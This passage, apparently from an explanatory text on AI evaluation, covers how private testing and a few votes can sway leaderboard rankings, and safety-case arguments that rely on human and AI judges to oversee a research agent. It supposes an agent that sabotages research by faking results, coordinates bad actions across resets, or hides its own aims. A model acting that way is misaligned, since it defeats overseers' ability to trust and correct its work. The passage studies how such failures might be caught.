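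New votes remove the effect of luck, but slowly if the site pools them with the old ones. A 20-point lead that came from luck would still be 10 points after an equal number of new votes. Arena said it would mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in if the company had tested more than ten versions at once. Discarding the votes that the company used to choose the version would remove the effect immediately.

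If people really prefer one version of a model to another, new votes won't remove that difference. Arena considers that a benefit, because testing helps companies find their best model. But if a version wins because it uses more emojis, it may not be the most accurate. The dispute over private testing is therefore partly about whether voters' preferences measure quality well.

Singh and colleagues also found that training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but gave limited benefits on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain from human voters. The result is still evidence that a model can get much better at one kind of test without improving much elsewhere.

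The top position can also depend on very few votes. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM changed the leader by removing two of 57,477 votes. They had searched for the most influential votes, so random mistakes would rarely have the same effect. The old and new leaders were also evidently almost tied. On MT-bench, a smaller test with carefully written questions and expert judges, the researchers had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes to change the leader. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, another leaderboard based on votes, gives some models shared ranks, which presents near-ties more honestly.

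Arena has since tightened its rules. Under the policy of Arena (2026), a company that tests a model before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same one. If the released model differs, Arena removes it until it can be tested again. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) also committed the site to logging every change of method. These rules make it more likely that a score belongs to the model people can use, but a model's popularity still isn't evidence that it is accurate. A hospital choosing a chatbot to advise on doses therefore needs a different test, though a company choosing one for casual conversation can reasonably start with the leaderboard because it can easily switch later.

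### What a safety case assumes about its judges

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Whoever writes one has to state their assumptions about human judges, which can go unstated in a leaderboard. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The developer trains the agent through debates and keeps training it during use. The agent works in an offline data centre, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper before the developer resets the data centre.

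The argument has four main claims: training has taught the agent to debate well, an agent that debates well gives mostly correct answers, its error rate will stay low during use, and errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm. The second claim depends on the judges. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training, so they worry only about errors in a consistent direction. People are too slow to judge every debate, so an AI model imitates them. The developer therefore has to show both that people's consistent errors are small enough and that the model imitates people accurately.

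Buhl and colleagues suggest testing human judges in subjects such as mathematics, where the right answers are known, and looking for known biases in other subjects. They acknowledge that success in mathematics may not carry over, that people may have undiscovered biases, and that nobody knows how small the errors need to be. They also exclude questions about values, so their argument wouldn't cover an agent that had to decide what to do with the creatures in Maya's game.

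The fourth claim makes some errors tolerable. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions before a reset, and sabotage would require at least 30 bad ones. If each action has an independent 1 per cent chance of being bad, the chance of 30 or more is below one in a million, but at 3 per cent it is about one in two. A fairly small error in estimating the judges' reliability could therefore make the argument fail. The argument could also fail if the agent coordinates its bad actions across resets, which Buhl and colleagues list as a possible failure.

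The argument also fails if a single action could cause a catastrophe, because the developer can't wait for a mistake and then retrain. Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet make a strong safety case of this kind, and expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts to secure.

### Errors in places nobody knows about

A follow-up, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025), considers judges who are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, where nobody knows which ones. Irving proposes letting the debater who attacks a claim overrule the judges' answers on up to that share of questions. The claim survives only if the argument for it still works. An argument that depends on one doubtful judgement would usually fail, while one with several separate lines of support could survive.

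It is hard to decide which questions to count when measuring how accurate judges are. Judges might be wrong on only 1 per cent of the questions people normally ask, but debaters trained to win could learn to ask mostly those questions. The labelling team has the same problem when training increases the share of misleading replies. Irving notes that the developer can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but still has to assume that the judges answer most of them correctly.

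Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answer. Irving replied that a larger team with more expertise and time could sometimes provide better answers for comparison. He also suggested raising ε until the system stopped making useful progress and then lowering it slightly, but admitted that this would set ε by competitiveness rather than safety.

Bowkis and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2025 sketch, extend the worry to AI systems that do safety research. They argue that people could approve a dangerous system even if no AI was trying to deceive them. Training on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice, and several pieces of research may share a mistake.

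Suppose a developer starts with even odds that a new model is secretly pursuing its own aims, and ten studies each double the odds that it is safe. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to 0.1 per cent. If they all rely on the same assumption and amount to only one piece of evidence, the chance is still 33 per cent. Reviewers could find no mistake in any of the ten studies and still be far too confident that the model is safe.

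Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen but don't measure how often it would. They suggest studying it with tasks that experts can judge and other people can't, or with finished research whose results the AI hasn't seen. Either would give the known answers that Dai asked for, though again only for questions that somebody can already answer.

A measured error rate can also go out of date. As Recchia and colleagues point out, judges may know things that a model does not, but they lose this advantage as models improve. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a related criticism, that AI researchers have tended to present a safety case as a justification after development, whereas engineers in established safety-critical industries use one to manage hazards throughout a system's life. To manage hazards this way, the labelling team would have to write new misleading requests after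 each major update, test the raters on them, and decide in advance what error rate would make it withdraw the filter.
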